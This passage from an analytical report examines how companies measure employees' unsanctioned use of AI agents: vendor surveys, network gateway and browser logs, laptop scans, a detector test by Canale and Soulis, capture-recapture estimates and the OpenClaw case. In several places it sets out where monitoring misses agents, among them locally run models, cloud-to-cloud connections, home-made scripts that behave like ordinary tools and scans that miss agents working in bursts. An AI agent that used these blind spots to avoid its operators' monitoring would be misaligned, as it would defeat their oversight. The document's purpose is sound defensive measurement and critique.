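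Companies of this size can easily meet that threshold, which takes only one agent used once in four weeks. If 800 such agents were scattered at random among 500 companies, an average of 1.6 each, about 80% of the companies would have at least one. The real total is presumably far higher, but it can't be worked out from the percentage. The count also leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code and anything else staff build or install outside those two products, so it could overstate the importance of agents in some companies and miss most of the agents in others.

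More importantly, the 80% figure doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the agents. Microsoft acknowledges that IT has approved some of them and not others, but doesn't say how many. Agents built on the employer's own Microsoft account are also among the easiest for an IT department to find. Microsoft's news pages quote the two figures together, which gives the impression that most large companies have agents and nearly a third of their staff use them without permission. But the first figure comes from product records at some of the largest companies in the United States, and the second comes from managers in ten countries, most of whom don't work at those companies.

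### Who pays for the questions

Nearly all of these surveys have a sponsor that sells related products. Okta first recommends assuming that shadow AI exists and looking for it with tools such as its own product for discovering agents. *Cyber Pulse* ends its advice with Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, and the Alliance's press release describes how Token's platform discovers agents across an enterprise. Lenovo, a computer maker, recommends a standard AI interface across the computers that staff use.

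A sponsor can get a large number without falsifying anything. It can recruit only people who already use AI, ask about "ever" instead of "this month", or count workflows along with agents. It can then put the most alarming result in the headline and leave less alarming ones in the body or unpublished. The most visible distortions in this group of surveys are in the headlines. Okta discloses that all the workers it surveyed used AI, and the Alliance states what Token paid for and helped to write. Readers who check the methods can correct for much of the distortion, but they can't check for surveys that a company decided not to publish.

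Sponsorship alone is a weak explanation for the differences between the surveys' figures. 1Password and Okta sell overlapping products and both benefit from worry about unapproved AI, yet 1Password's figure is about half of Okta's. Deloitte, which sells advice rather than agent scanners, found that nearly a quarter of UK workers used unsanctioned tools, close to 1Password's 28% for the same country. Excluding the vendors' surveys would therefore still leave evidence of the problem and would mostly remove the figures near 50%, which already depended on surveying large companies or recent AI users, or on including the word "ever" in the question.

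Spending on a more representative sample would improve these surveys more than spending on a larger one. None of the published accounts of the employee surveys above describes a probability sample, in which every worker has a known chance of selection. Okta's respondents came from a recruited online panel, and people who fill in online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with web tools than a typical employee. Surveying 25,000 people instead of 500 reduces random error but not this kind of bias.

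## What network and browser logs show

Web security companies can measure AI use without surveying anyone, because their software handles their customers' traffic. Their logs show that coding agents spread from almost no organisations to most within a year, and that roughly half of AI use involves personal accounts. The logs don't record whether anyone reviewed a tool before staff began using it. The number of users also becomes hard to interpret as agents do more of the work.

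### From a web request to a count

When a developer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a work laptop, the company can route the laptop's web traffic through a gateway, a checkpoint run by a security provider such as Netskope. The gateway decrypts each request, inspects it, encrypts it again and passes it on to Anthropic. This works only if Claude Code trusts the gateway's certificate. *Block Claude Web and Desktop, Allow Claude CLI on Windows*, a guide by Netskope employee Zulkifal B A (2026), says that on Windows, Claude Code uses its own list of trusted certificates and runs into errors until somebody adds the gateway's. If the company exempts Claude Code from inspection instead, the gateway can record little more than the address the laptop contacted.

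That address identifies the service. For example, a ChatGPT conversation in the browser goes to chatgpt.com, while a program that calls OpenAI's models goes to api.openai.com. Once the gateway has decrypted the traffic, it can also read the User-Agent, a short label that a program attaches to its requests. Claude Code's label contains "claude-cli" or "claude-code", and the Claude desktop app's label contains both "Claude" and "Electron". Agents built with popular frameworks often have recognisable labels too, such as "langchain".

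But whoever writes a program chooses its label, and a home-made script may give only the name of a general-purpose web library. The gateway can then detect that a program is calling a model, but not whether that program is an agent. In May 2025, 66% of organisations in Netskope's data had traffic to api.openai.com, which could have come from third-party tools, custom tools or agents.

The gateway usually tells personal accounts from company ones by their email domain. *App Instance Awareness* (Anmol, 2025) gives gmail.com as an example of a domain to block and the employer's own domain as one to allow, but notes that the method doesn't work for every AI app. For Claude, the gateway learns the domain only from login events. *Anthropic Claude* (Singh, 2026) notes that this detection is off by default and that signing in through Google triggers no login event. For Gemini, Netskope takes the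 account from posted prompts because the gateway does not yet support login events there. A published split between personal and company accounts therefore combines data from apps where the gateway identifies the account type more reliably with data from apps where it does so less reliably.

The provider then groups the records by user and by week, and divides the number of active users by the number of people the gateway covers. For a figure such as "75% of organisations", it counts organisations instead.

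LayerX, which the internet company Akamai recently bought, sells an extension that companies install in their employees' browsers. LayerX says the extension lets it see users' activity in the browser. The extension reads pages after the browser has decrypted them, so it can record prompts and the account in use without a gateway. It can't detect an agent that runs in a command window.

### Coding agents in three-quarters of organisations

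Netskope's AI Report of July 2026 covers June 2025 to July 2026. By the end of that period, 75% of organisations in its data used Claude Code and 58% used OpenAI's Codex, up from less than 1% each a year earlier. The share using any AI coding tool doubled from 42% to 84%, so by the end at least 49% must have used both Claude Code and Codex. If the organisations in the data stayed the same, at least 33% of them went from having no AI coding tool to having Claude Code within the year, and their security teams had no earlier review of a similar product to build on.

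These are shares of organisations, not of employees, but other data make it unlikely that most of these organisations have only one user. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), from a company that sells data-tracking software, found that 55.5% of developers at the company's customers used an AI coding assistant in June 2026, up from 49.5% in December but down from a peak of 60.5% in May.

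The logs don't show how many organisations reviewed Claude Code before using it, so the share with an unreviewed copy could be anywhere from zero to 75%. Estimating the adoption gap requires the arrival rate and the average lag between first use and the end of review, and the logs give only the arrival rate. Use rose from under 1% of organisations to 75% in a year, so on average about six more in every hundred started using Claude Code each month. Once that pace was established, an average lag of two months would have left about 12 in every hundred using it unreviewed at any time. An average lag of six months would have left about 37.

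Network and browser logs could help measure how long AI agents are in use before security review, because they record when a tool first appeared on the network, a date that review records often lack. A company could compare that date with its own review tickets. Changes in blocking rules are weaker evidence of when a review took place. In May 2025, 25% of organisations in Netskope's data blocked every attempt to use Grok, xAI's chatbot, and only 8.5% saw any use of it. The number blocking it had peaked in April. Netskope says this is because organisations tend to block new apps while they carry out security reviews. An organisation may therefore lift a block because it has finished its review, or only because enough people complained.

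The same July 2026 report describes a surge in agents' connections to outside tools. Over ten weeks, the number of people using remote MCP servers, which are hosted on the internet, rose by 250% and the number of transactions rose by 375%. A 375% rise would bring transactions to 4.75 times their earlier level, but the report's summary and *Beyond Shadow AI* (Canzanese, 2026), the blog post that announced the report, both call the increase fourfold. Fourfold would fit better if transactions had reached 375% of their earlier level. Transactions per user rose by 36% if both percentages are increases, or by 50% if both are percentages of the earlier level.

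The size of the surge is hard to judge without a starting number, and better detection may explain part of the increase. Converge Digest reported in December 2025 that Netskope's MCP security features were still in preview and due for general release in the first half of 2026. If customers switched them on during those ten weeks, some existing traffic would have looked new. The figures also leave out MCP servers on the employee's own computer, including those that let an agent edit local files.

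Netskope reported in August 2025 that 5.5% of organisations had users running agents on-premises that they had built with popular frameworks, based on data from February to May of that year. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 75% for Claude Code, because it covers agents that staff assembled themselves rather than a finished product. It also isn't a total for all agents. In the same report, 14% of organisations used Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, to build or run agents, and 39% used GitHub Copilot, which already had an agent mode.

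The reports also count users in incompatible ways. The August 2025 report says that 7.6% of people in a typical organisation used generative AI apps each month as of May 2025. The July 2026 report puts *weekly* use at 34% at about the same time. Anyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so both figures can't be right for the same people and the same definition. Netskope's *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 gives a third figure, 15% of users active each month, from data that run to October 2025. Its figure of 18,000 prompts a month is within the range in the July 2026 report, which works out at roughly 6,500 to 20,500. This suggests that Netskope mainly changed which people or apps it counted. Each report uses data from Netskope's customers, and at least two use an unspecified subset of them.

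### Personal accounts as a proxy

Gateways and browser extensions can't detect a security review, so their makers report personal account use instead. The table below shows how the split among AI users has changed in Netskope's data. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from subtracting the overlap Netskope reported, and the 2024 row sums to 99% because of rounding.

| Date | Only company-managed apps | Both | Only personal apps |
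|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 21% | 4% | 74% |
| October 2025 | 53% | 9% | 38% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 14% | 30% |

The share of AI users who use personal apps at all fell from 78% to 47% in the first year, but only to 44% by July 2026. In August 2025 Netskope had expected it to drop below 40% by the end of that year. According to the July 2026 report, the move towards managed apps stopped around March and has since reversed slightly. Giving people an approved tool evidently doesn't always end their personal use, since one in five users of managed apps now also uses a personal one, up from about one in seven in October 2025.

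Netskope concludes that shadow AI "is here to stay" and that organisations have chosen to put guardrails around personal apps instead of moving everyone onto managed ones. A popular new product could also keep personal use going. Claude's popularity has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and in LayerX's data 61% of Claude conversations are outside corporate accounts. If employees tend to try a new tool on their own account before their employer buys it, the share of use on personal accounts will rise when new products appear and fall as employers buy them.

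Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses LayerX's browser data, found that 47.11% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. Netskope's 44% is a share of people, so it does not confirm this figure. A few heavy users can strongly affect a share of conversations. The busiest 5% of users had at least 144 conversations each, against an average of 36, so they accounted for at least a fifth of the total. Judging by the platform breakdown in LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), ChatGPT alone produced about three-quarters of the personal-identity conversations, so the 47% mostly reflects how people sign in to that one chatbot.

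Akamai also writes that 14.4% of enterprise AI conversations used a company email address with a personal licence. In the original LayerX data, that figure is a share of conversations under company identities only, or about 7.6% of all conversations. Another 47.11% were under personal identities, so about 55% of all conversations took place without a company licence. Classifying conversations by email domain alone would have counted the 7.6% as company use.

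A third source, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, gives a higher figure. It found that 67% of users reach AI services from non-corporate accounts on company devices, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). Verizon's data also show how easily use of AI can be misreported as use of unapproved AI. The summary at the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that use of unapproved AI tripled to 45% of employees, but further down the release gives 45% as the share who use AI tools frequently. In the passage that National Law Review quotes, the report itself describes these people as regular users of AI, "authorized or not".

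A personal account is a reasonable hint that nobody reviewed a chatbot's use, though some employers knowingly allow it, but account type is a poor indicator of whether an agent was reviewed. A developer may sign in to Claude Code with a company account and connect it to a customer database that no reviewer considered, and the log will show managed use. An agent that connects with an access key, as many scripts do, may never produce a login event that includes an email domain. Netskope's published split also covers all kinds of AI apps, so the 30% who use only personal apps can't be treated as the share of *agent* users on personal accounts.

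Telemetry from the security company Reco comes closer to measuring oversight. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026), a contributed article, reports that 80% of the AI tools in that telemetry operated without IT oversight, and that small and medium-sized businesses averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. But the 80% is a share of tools, so an obscure transcription app counts as much as ChatGPT. In the LayerX data, fewer than 5% of users had accessed any one application ranked below the top ten, and almost none had accessed the thirtieth. Most of a company's tools could therefore lack oversight even if most of its AI use took place in a few approved ones. A lack of IT oversight is also broader than a missing security review, and the article doesn't say how Reco determined which tools lacked oversight.

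### Why weekly use is 59% in one source and 18% in another

In the median organisation in Netskope's July 2026 data, 59% of users used AI apps each week. LayerX puts weekly use at 18.24%, and Cyberhaven found that 37.7% of employees used generative AI web applications in June 2026. All three companies take their figures from automatic records, so people forgetting or hiding their use in a survey can't explain the difference.

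Timing explains only a little of the gap between LayerX's and Netskope's figures. LayerX's report appeared in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), and its data cover about a year in which use was growing. But LayerX's 18% is also well below the 34% at the start of Netskope's series. Even over a window longer than a quarter, only 47.67% of LayerX's users had used AI at all, which is less than Netskope's figure for a single week.

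The definition of a user probably matters more. LayerX reports the percentage of users "who write AI prompts", and its extension works in the browser. Netskope counts people who interact with AI apps, and its gateway can also detect traffic from desktop programs and command-line tools. Someone whose code editor calls a model in the background could be active every week in Netskope's data and never appear in LayerX's.

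The two companies may also average differently. Netskope reports the median organisation, which gives a firm of 100 people as much weight as one of 10,000. LayerX appears to report a share of all the users on its platform. If two firms have 100 employees each, of whom 59% use AI, and a third has 10,000, of whom 17.4% do, the median firm's rate is 59% but the combined workforce's is 18%. Real customers won't differ this neatly, but in Cyberhaven's data, 42.3% of employees at companies with up to 1,500 staff used these applications, against 31.5% at larger ones.

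Netskope's own reports differ just as much. Its monthly figure for October 2025, 15%, is about half of LayerX's 30.47%, so a reader who had only that earlier report would conclude that Netskope finds less AI use than LayerX. Averaging the published figures would therefore make little sense. LayerX is the better source for how many people type prompts into a browser, and Netskope's July 2026 report is better for how many have any contact with an AI service, but neither gives the share of employees who use agents.

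### Agents that leave little or no trace

All of these samples are drawn from customers of security companies. These organisations may use more AI than average, since they are often large or technical, but they are also better able to block it. In Netskope's data, 90% of organisations block at least some AI apps, and the average organisation blocks ten. A company without a gateway or extension has no such controls, and its unreviewed agents are missing from the figures. Customer data could therefore overstate or understate the adoption gap in the wider economy.

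Employees' own phones and laptops usually bypass the company's gateway, so a fall in logged use may not mean that actual use has fallen. Someone who is blocked at work can send the file home and continue there. Logged use then falls, but the file is now on a computer that the employer doesn't control.

Some agents need no outside service. In the July 2026 report, 41% of organisations use Ollama, a free program for downloading models and running them locally. A gateway may record the download, but if the agent, the model and its tools are all on one machine, later work produces no traffic for the gateway to inspect. Endpoint detection, which looks for programs on the computer, can find some of these agents.

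Agents that run in a provider's cloud are hard to follow because their data may never pass through the employee's laptop. When an employee connects ChatGPT to the company's SharePoint files, for example, the two services can exchange data directly. A Netskope guide to securing Claude warns that monitoring network traffic alone misses much of what users do inside the product, and recommends collecting records from the provider. LayerX can see some of these connections from the browser. It found them for only 0.16% of its users, but those users had an average of 4.5 each, so even this small group may give AI services access to a good deal of company data.

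### When an agent's traffic looks like a person's

Over the year to July 2026, weekly prompts in a typical organisation rose from 1,498 to 4,731, which Netskope attributes mainly to agents. Prompts grew 3.2-fold while the share of active users grew only 1.7-fold, so prompts per active user appear to have risen about 1.8-fold. Many of those users won't have typed any more than before, because an agent told to fix a bug can call the model dozens of times under the login of whoever started it.

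User counts also don't show how often each agent is used. At companies with more than 100 Claude Code users, Cyberhaven recorded an average of 6.45 Claude Code launches per machine per day, against 2.15 for Codex. Two companies with the same number of coding-agent users could therefore differ threefold in daily launches, and launch counts don't show what the agents do once they start.

*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) explains why the problem gets worse as agents become more independent. The paper proposes a way to judge from usage records how far a workforce has changed its habits. The method assumes that a person starts each interaction, which holds for chatbots and, with some adjustment, for agents that people start and supervise. The assumption fails for agents that run on a schedule or respond to a trigger. People who successfully hand work over to such an agent make fewer requests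 themselves, so their recorded usage falls just as it would if they had given up on the tool.

Suppose a finance team sends an assistant 200 requests a week to match invoices to payments, then sets up an agent that does the job every night. The team's own requests fall to 20 a week. Young's method flags a group whose later activity is below 40% of its earlier level. It would therefore report that the team's use had decayed and recommend winning the team back, even though the agent now handles more invoices than before without anyone starting each run.

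The same handover can also raise a count. If the gateway attributes the nightly traffic to the employee who set up the agent, that person appears as a heavy user, even while on holiday. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard, as Young describes it, counts someone as active only if they took an intentional action in the past 28 days, so an employee whose agent does all the work could drop out of its count. The gateway would then show rising use and the dashboard falling use in the same office, though both counts would be correct by their own definitions.

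Young's argument about scheduled agents rests on logic, and the paper has no field data on how often the mistake occurs. Young tested the method on simulated groups of 167 users over 149 days. It correctly identified the five kinds of failed adoption built into the simulation, but Young developed the thresholds and the simulated groups together and says this result doesn't establish accuracy in real companies.

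SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Netskope had added a way to detect non-human traffic patterns in MCP sessions. The documentation for Netskope's *Agentic Broker* describes a dashboard that shows sessions, active servers and requests for tools. Counting those requests would come closer to measuring agent exposure than counting users, at least for the MCP traffic that the gateway can see.

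Young suggests also recording the outcome of each piece of an agent's work: finished without review, accepted by a person, overridden by a person, passed to a person by the agent, or abandoned. This record would distinguish a team that had delegated a task from one that had stopped using the tool, and would show whether anyone was still checking the results. But to detect an override, a company has to link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output. Production systems often don't record that link, and Young has not yet built this part of the method.

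## What scans of work computers find and miss

A gateway's log shows that a laptop contacted a model provider, but often doesn't show which program made the connection. A scan of the laptop can identify the program, and can also find agents whose traffic never reaches the gateway. Scans are good at finding commercial agents but much less reliable at finding home-made ones. The best-known figures from scans cover only software developers, and the company that published them has not explained how it chose those developers.

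### What an agent leaves behind

Canale and Soulis divide the evidence on a Windows computer into six layers: the program's identity (such as its file name and publisher's signature), running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and history. History includes Windows' record of programs that have run and the date an agent's history folder last changed. Processes and connections show what is happening at the moment of the scan, while the other layers can reveal an agent that isn't running.

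Configuration files are most useful for finding MCP servers. A server on the employee's computer can exchange messages with the agent without using the network, so a gateway can't record them, but the agent's settings still list the server. Slides from a talk at the MCP Dev Summit describe this as a major gap in network monitoring and point to the settings files in users' folders. A scan also works on a laptop away from the office network, and it can find an agent whose model runs locally.

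The table shows where Canale and Soulis expect the clearest evidence for each of their nine classes of agent.

| Class | Example | Layers with the clearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All except installation records |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All except running processes |
| AI code editors | Cursor | All except running processes |
| Agents inside an ordinary code editor | GitHub Copilot | Connections, installation, configuration |
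| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | Connections, installation |
| Home-made agents | A short script | Processes, connections |
| Supporting software | An MCP server | Processes, configuration |

On the test workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A short Python script with a similar connection and command shell left evidence in two. Its installation records and history pointed only to Python, which many developers use for ordinary work.

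Many scanners look for known products, so their counts depend on the length of their lists. Microsoft lists more than 20 local agents that its Defender software can discover on Windows and macOS. Canale and Soulis built a free scanner, Agent Detector, with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for the online services that agents contact.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify an agent

Security software often detects unknown malware by its behavior, but using this method to find agents could also flag ordinary developer tools. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. `npm install`, a command that JavaScript developers use to download packages, behaves similarly because it fetches files over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts.

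Canale and Soulis make the argument precise by splitting what an observer can record about a program into behaviour, β, and identity, ι. Behaviour covers the pattern of processes, commands and connections. Identity covers names, including those of the software and of the service it contacts. Two programs a and b are "behavioural twins" if

β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

If an AI agent and an ordinary script behave the same way, a detector that uses only behaviour must give both the same result. It will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script.

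The logic is sound but doesn't show how often twins occur. Real agents may also differ from ordinary scripts in finer ways, such as the timing of a model's reply as it arrives. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and did not test such features. Their own detector combines behaviour with identity. It reports a probable agent when a program connects to a known model service and has also started a command shell or similar program. An agent that edits files without starting another program doesn't trigger this rule, so detecting it requires other evidence.

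An agent's behaviour and identity don't show whether anyone reviewed it. Agent Detector compares what it finds with the employer's list of approved tools and services, so it can't show whether anyone reviewed a particular use of an approved tool, and neither can a network log.

### A test on one workstation

To test the detector, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents that imitated real ones without doing real work. Most repeatedly contacted a model service and sent harmless commands to a shell. They used an invalid key, so no model ever replied. The test also included three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine benign workloads. Three of the nine imitated the agents' behaviour but contacted ordinary services, five were common developer tasks, and one was a script that had inherited an AI-related setting.

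They ran each test five times with ordinary user rights and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. A program counts as detected in the table if the method flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

| Method | Agents found, of 12 | AI components found, of 3 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script-running program with a connection and a shell | 9 | 1 | 4 |
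| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, as expected. Searching for known names found the real tools running on the workstation but missed all the synthetic agents, because none was a known product.

Agent Detector's perfect score needs several qualifications, most of which Canale and Soulis make themselves. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. In another five runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. It also scanned within seconds of each agent starting, but in normal use it would scan hourly. Earlier versions missed four of the agents and wrongly flagged one benign workload, and the researchers corrected the detector after seeing those results. Those five cases show that the corrections work, but they no longer test how the detector handles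 something new.

Even without these problems, the test could not give an error rate for a real workforce. The 12 agents cover different types of software, but they weren't chosen to match how common each type is in offices. A company where nearly everyone uses Claude Code would get different results from one where most people use home-made scripts. Repeating each case five times shows whether a result is stable, but adds no new kinds of agent.

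The samples are also small. If the 12 agents were a random sample, then at 95% confidence, finding all of them would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Flagging none of nine benign workloads would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 34%.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, 500 of them with an agent, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That is 190 false alarms, so even if the detector found every agent, more than a quarter of the flagged laptops would have none. Nine tests are too few to rule out a 2% rate, because a detector with a 2% chance of flagging each benign workload would still pass all nine about five times in six.

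Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently on a pilot group of employees for a few weeks. That would show how common unapproved agents are in the group and what share of them are home-made. Estimating the error rate would also require checking a sample of the computers by hand, including some where the detector found nothing.

### When a scan happens, and what it counts

A scan captures a single moment, so it can miss an agent that works in bursts. Canale and Soulis scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals while it was working, and the detector reported it 15 times. If each hourly scan independently had that chance of detecting the agent, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it on a day when it worked throughout. If the same agent ran for only five minutes a day, hourly scans would find it on about 3% of days.

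For some model providers, the detector can match a connection to the provider only during the first few minutes. In the test, no match lasted more than five minutes, although the agents stayed connected. Scans of company laptops also miss agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud or on personal devices, and the scanner can't inspect some environments on the laptop itself.

Scans can also overcount. On the test workstation, Agent Detector found traces of eight AI products, but three were leftovers from tools that were no longer installed. It labels leftovers separately, but a scanner that counted every settings folder would have reported eight products instead of five. With administrator rights, Agent Detector also found two background services that run whether or not anyone uses their applications, so an "active" program may not be in use.

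The history that Agent Detector reads can show when someone last used a tool, but measuring the review lag requires the date of first use. Regular scans would narrow that date for tools that appear between scans.

### Half of which developers?

Canale and Soulis cite evidence from real machines, a study of nearly 10,000 developer environments in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. The figures come from *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), a blog post by Snyk, which sells security software to developers' employers. On the same day, Snyk (2026) announced a product for finding and controlling MCP servers, and put the sample at nearly 9,700.

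Snyk doesn't explain in either announcement who the developers were, how many employers they worked for or how their machines came to be in the data. The download page for Snyk's full report, *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026), describes them as both "surveyed" and "scanned", and gives the source as anonymised telemetry. According to Canale and Soulis, Snyk's scanning now includes a tool that began as MCP-Scan, a program for checking MCP servers. If many of the developers chose to run such a program, the sample would over-represent people with MCP servers, who have the most reason to use it.

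The 50.8% is most safely read as describing developers whose machines Snyk's software happened to scan, and it can't be applied to employees in general. If a company of 1,000 people had 100 developers and the figure held for them, about 51 would have an MCP server. That would be about 5% of the staff if nobody else had one.

Snyk also reports that 37% of developers ran three or more coding environments, which leaves an oddly low 6% with exactly two. The sample may mix enthusiasts who try many tools with developers who use one or none, or the scan may have counted leftover settings or editor extensions as separate environments. Snyk writes that developers were "running" these tools, but an installed tool may go unused for months.

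None of these figures shows how many of the MCP servers lacked a review. Canale and Soulis write that MCP servers "were found" on developers' machines outside the central inventory, but Snyk's post warns only that they "may be installed" there and gives no count.

Reco's telemetry, the source of the figure that 80% of AI tools lack IT oversight, does record whether companies have approved an application. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that companies had authorised 79% of their online applications overall. AI tools therefore seem much less likely than other software to be approved, at least among Reco's customers.

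Other inventories count different things. Pluto Security, another security vendor, reports that the number of distinct MCP servers on employees' computers grew by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026 in four customer environments. At that pace, the number would double every three to four months. But four customers are too few to support a general growth rate, and a count of distinct servers doesn't rise when more people install a server that has already been counted. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint security software, detected more than 1,800 AI applications and nearly 160 million installed copies or instances across its customers' devices, but those totals include applications that are not agents.

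### The claim that security teams see a third

Canale and Soulis also repeat a claim that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real "AI footprint". The claim comes from a Snyk press release, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026). Snyk did not compare security teams' lists with what was actually in use, as the claim suggests, and its data did not come from work computers.

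Snyk scanned about 1.39 million code repositories, where its customers keep source code. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports an average of 0.080 AI models per repository and 0.241 AI components of all kinds, including models, datasets, MCP servers and supporting tools. Models therefore made up about 33% of the AI components.

The "third" is therefore the share of detected AI components that are models. It would equal the share that security teams see only if they listed every model and nothing else. Snyk's technology chief, Manoj Nair, says almost no security leaders can tell what is invoking their approved models. This may be true, but it is his impression, and the repository scans can't confirm it.

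The data also give little support to the headline's claim that the blind spot is "growing fast". The first edition, Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), reported 0.24 models and 0.68 components per repository. The ratio of components to models rose only from 2.8 to 3.0 between editions, while the number of components per repository fell by almost two-thirds. That fall probably reflects the second edition's much larger group of customers rather than a decline in AI use. The share of customers with an agent framework or MCP server rose from 28.4% to 33%, but the change in the sample affects that comparison too.

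CrowdStrike's *Shadow AI Visibility Service* page gives an example closer to what the "third" seems to describe. One customer had counted 150 agents, and CrowdStrike found more than 500. If both counted the same kinds of agent, the customer knew of at most 30% of them. But the search covered cloud services and online software as well as computers. CrowdStrike also sells these searches, so it has little reason to advertise a customer whose own count was accurate.

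### Estimating what two sources both miss

CrowdStrike's 500 may also be too low, because its search could have missed agents. Comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many agents are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what proportion of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that network logs find 60 agents in a company, scans find 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The scans found 30 of the 60 agents in the logs, or half. If they also found half of all the agents in the company, the 50 they found imply a total of 100. In general,

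estimated total = (found by logs × found by scans) / found by both = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents. The estimated total is 100, so about 20 are on neither list. The 95% range for that total is roughly 84 to 115, counting only error due to chance.

This calculation assumes that being in the logs makes an agent neither more nor less likely to turn up in a scan. That is doubtful for AI agents, because both methods easily recognise popular products and can miss home-made scripts. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low.

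For example, suppose a company has 100 commercial agents and 100 home-made ones. Each of two methods finds 80% of the commercial agents and 10% of the home-made ones, independently within each group. Each list then has 90 agents, and 65 appear on both. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 65 ≈ 125, but the true total is 200. Together the lists contain 115 different agents, so by this estimate about 10 are missing, when in fact 85 are.

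The same error occurs if the security team uses network logs to decide which laptops to scan. The scans will then find many agents that already appear in the logs, and the large overlap will make both sources look more complete than they are.

The estimate can also be too high. If the logs mostly cover office desktops and the scans mostly cover travelling laptops, few agents will appear on both lists. Some shared agents may also go unmatched, because a log may identify an agent by user and online service, while a scan identifies it by computer and product. If the company fails to match 10 of the 30 shared agents in the first example, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises from 100 to 150. The estimate also rises if a scan counts leftover files as agents, or if the company compares a log from January with a scan from June, because many agents will have been added or removed in between.

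If a company compares the same computers over the same week and matches the records carefully, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because both methods depend on recognising known products or services. It is then best treated as a rough minimum. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many of the customer's 150 agents were among the 500 it found, so its example can't provide even a rough minimum. An overlap of 120 would give an estimate of 150 × 500 / 120 = 625.

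Estimating commercial and home-made agents separately removes some of the bias. In the company with 100 of each, the commercial estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 and the home-made estimate is 10 × 10 / 1 = 100, both correct. But the home-made estimate depends on a single agent that appears on both lists. With two shared agents it would drop to 50, and with none it would be undefined.

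## OpenClaw: one agent followed from release to company controls

Logs and scans can help a company estimate how many agents it has missed, but they rarely show how long an agent ran before anyone in security assessed it. The dates are better documented for OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own computers. Official warnings and a free detection script came out about a month after it took the name Clawdbot, and Nvidia's security layer for companies came out after about ten weeks. No employer appears to have published how long its own security review took.

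Users connect OpenClaw to a language model such as Claude and send it instructions through WhatsApp, Slack or another chat app. It can run commands, edit files, control a browser and answer email. The consultancy BCG explains that it can also work without a new instruction, because a "heartbeat" wakes it at regular intervals.

### Two release dates

Accounts of the release date differ by two months. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, date the launch of Clawdbot to 24 November 2025. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, wrote on 3 February that the agent had appeared the week before.

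The software now called OpenClaw dates from November 2025, according to the version history of its README file, the project's introductory page, which Willison (2026) examined. On 24 November the file described Warelay, a program for relaying WhatsApp messages. By 3 December the project was CLAWDIS, a gateway for AI agents, and by 19 December it was a "Personal AI Assistant". The name Clawdbot appeared on 4 January 2026. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the developer, Peter Steinberger, changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 30 January.

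Most people heard of OpenClaw in the last week of January. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for security weaknesses, saw almost 1,000 installations online between 1 and 27 January. The number in its daily scans then rose by 177% in one day.

### Token Security's 22%

The best-known figure for workplace use comes from Token Security, which also paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on unknown agents. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026) reports that 22% of Token's customers had employees actively using Clawdbot. Token's page is now dated October, but *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) covered the finding on 29 January.

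The 22% is a share of customers, but Business of Tech reported it as the share of *employees* at these customers who were running the agent. If each customer had 1,000 employees, all equally and independently likely to use it, a usage rate of about one employee in 4,000 would be enough for 22% of customers to have at least one user. The misreading would then overstate use by a factor of nearly 900.

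Token doesn't give the number of customers either. If it checked 50, 11 had a user, and even with a random sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 13% to 35%. Token's customers aren't a random sample, since they buy software for tracking agents and machine accounts. Those it names include online businesses such as Udemy, Klaviyo and Lemonade, where early adopters are probably common. Token made the finding in "less than a week of analysis", but Balilti doesn't say what period of use the analysis covered.

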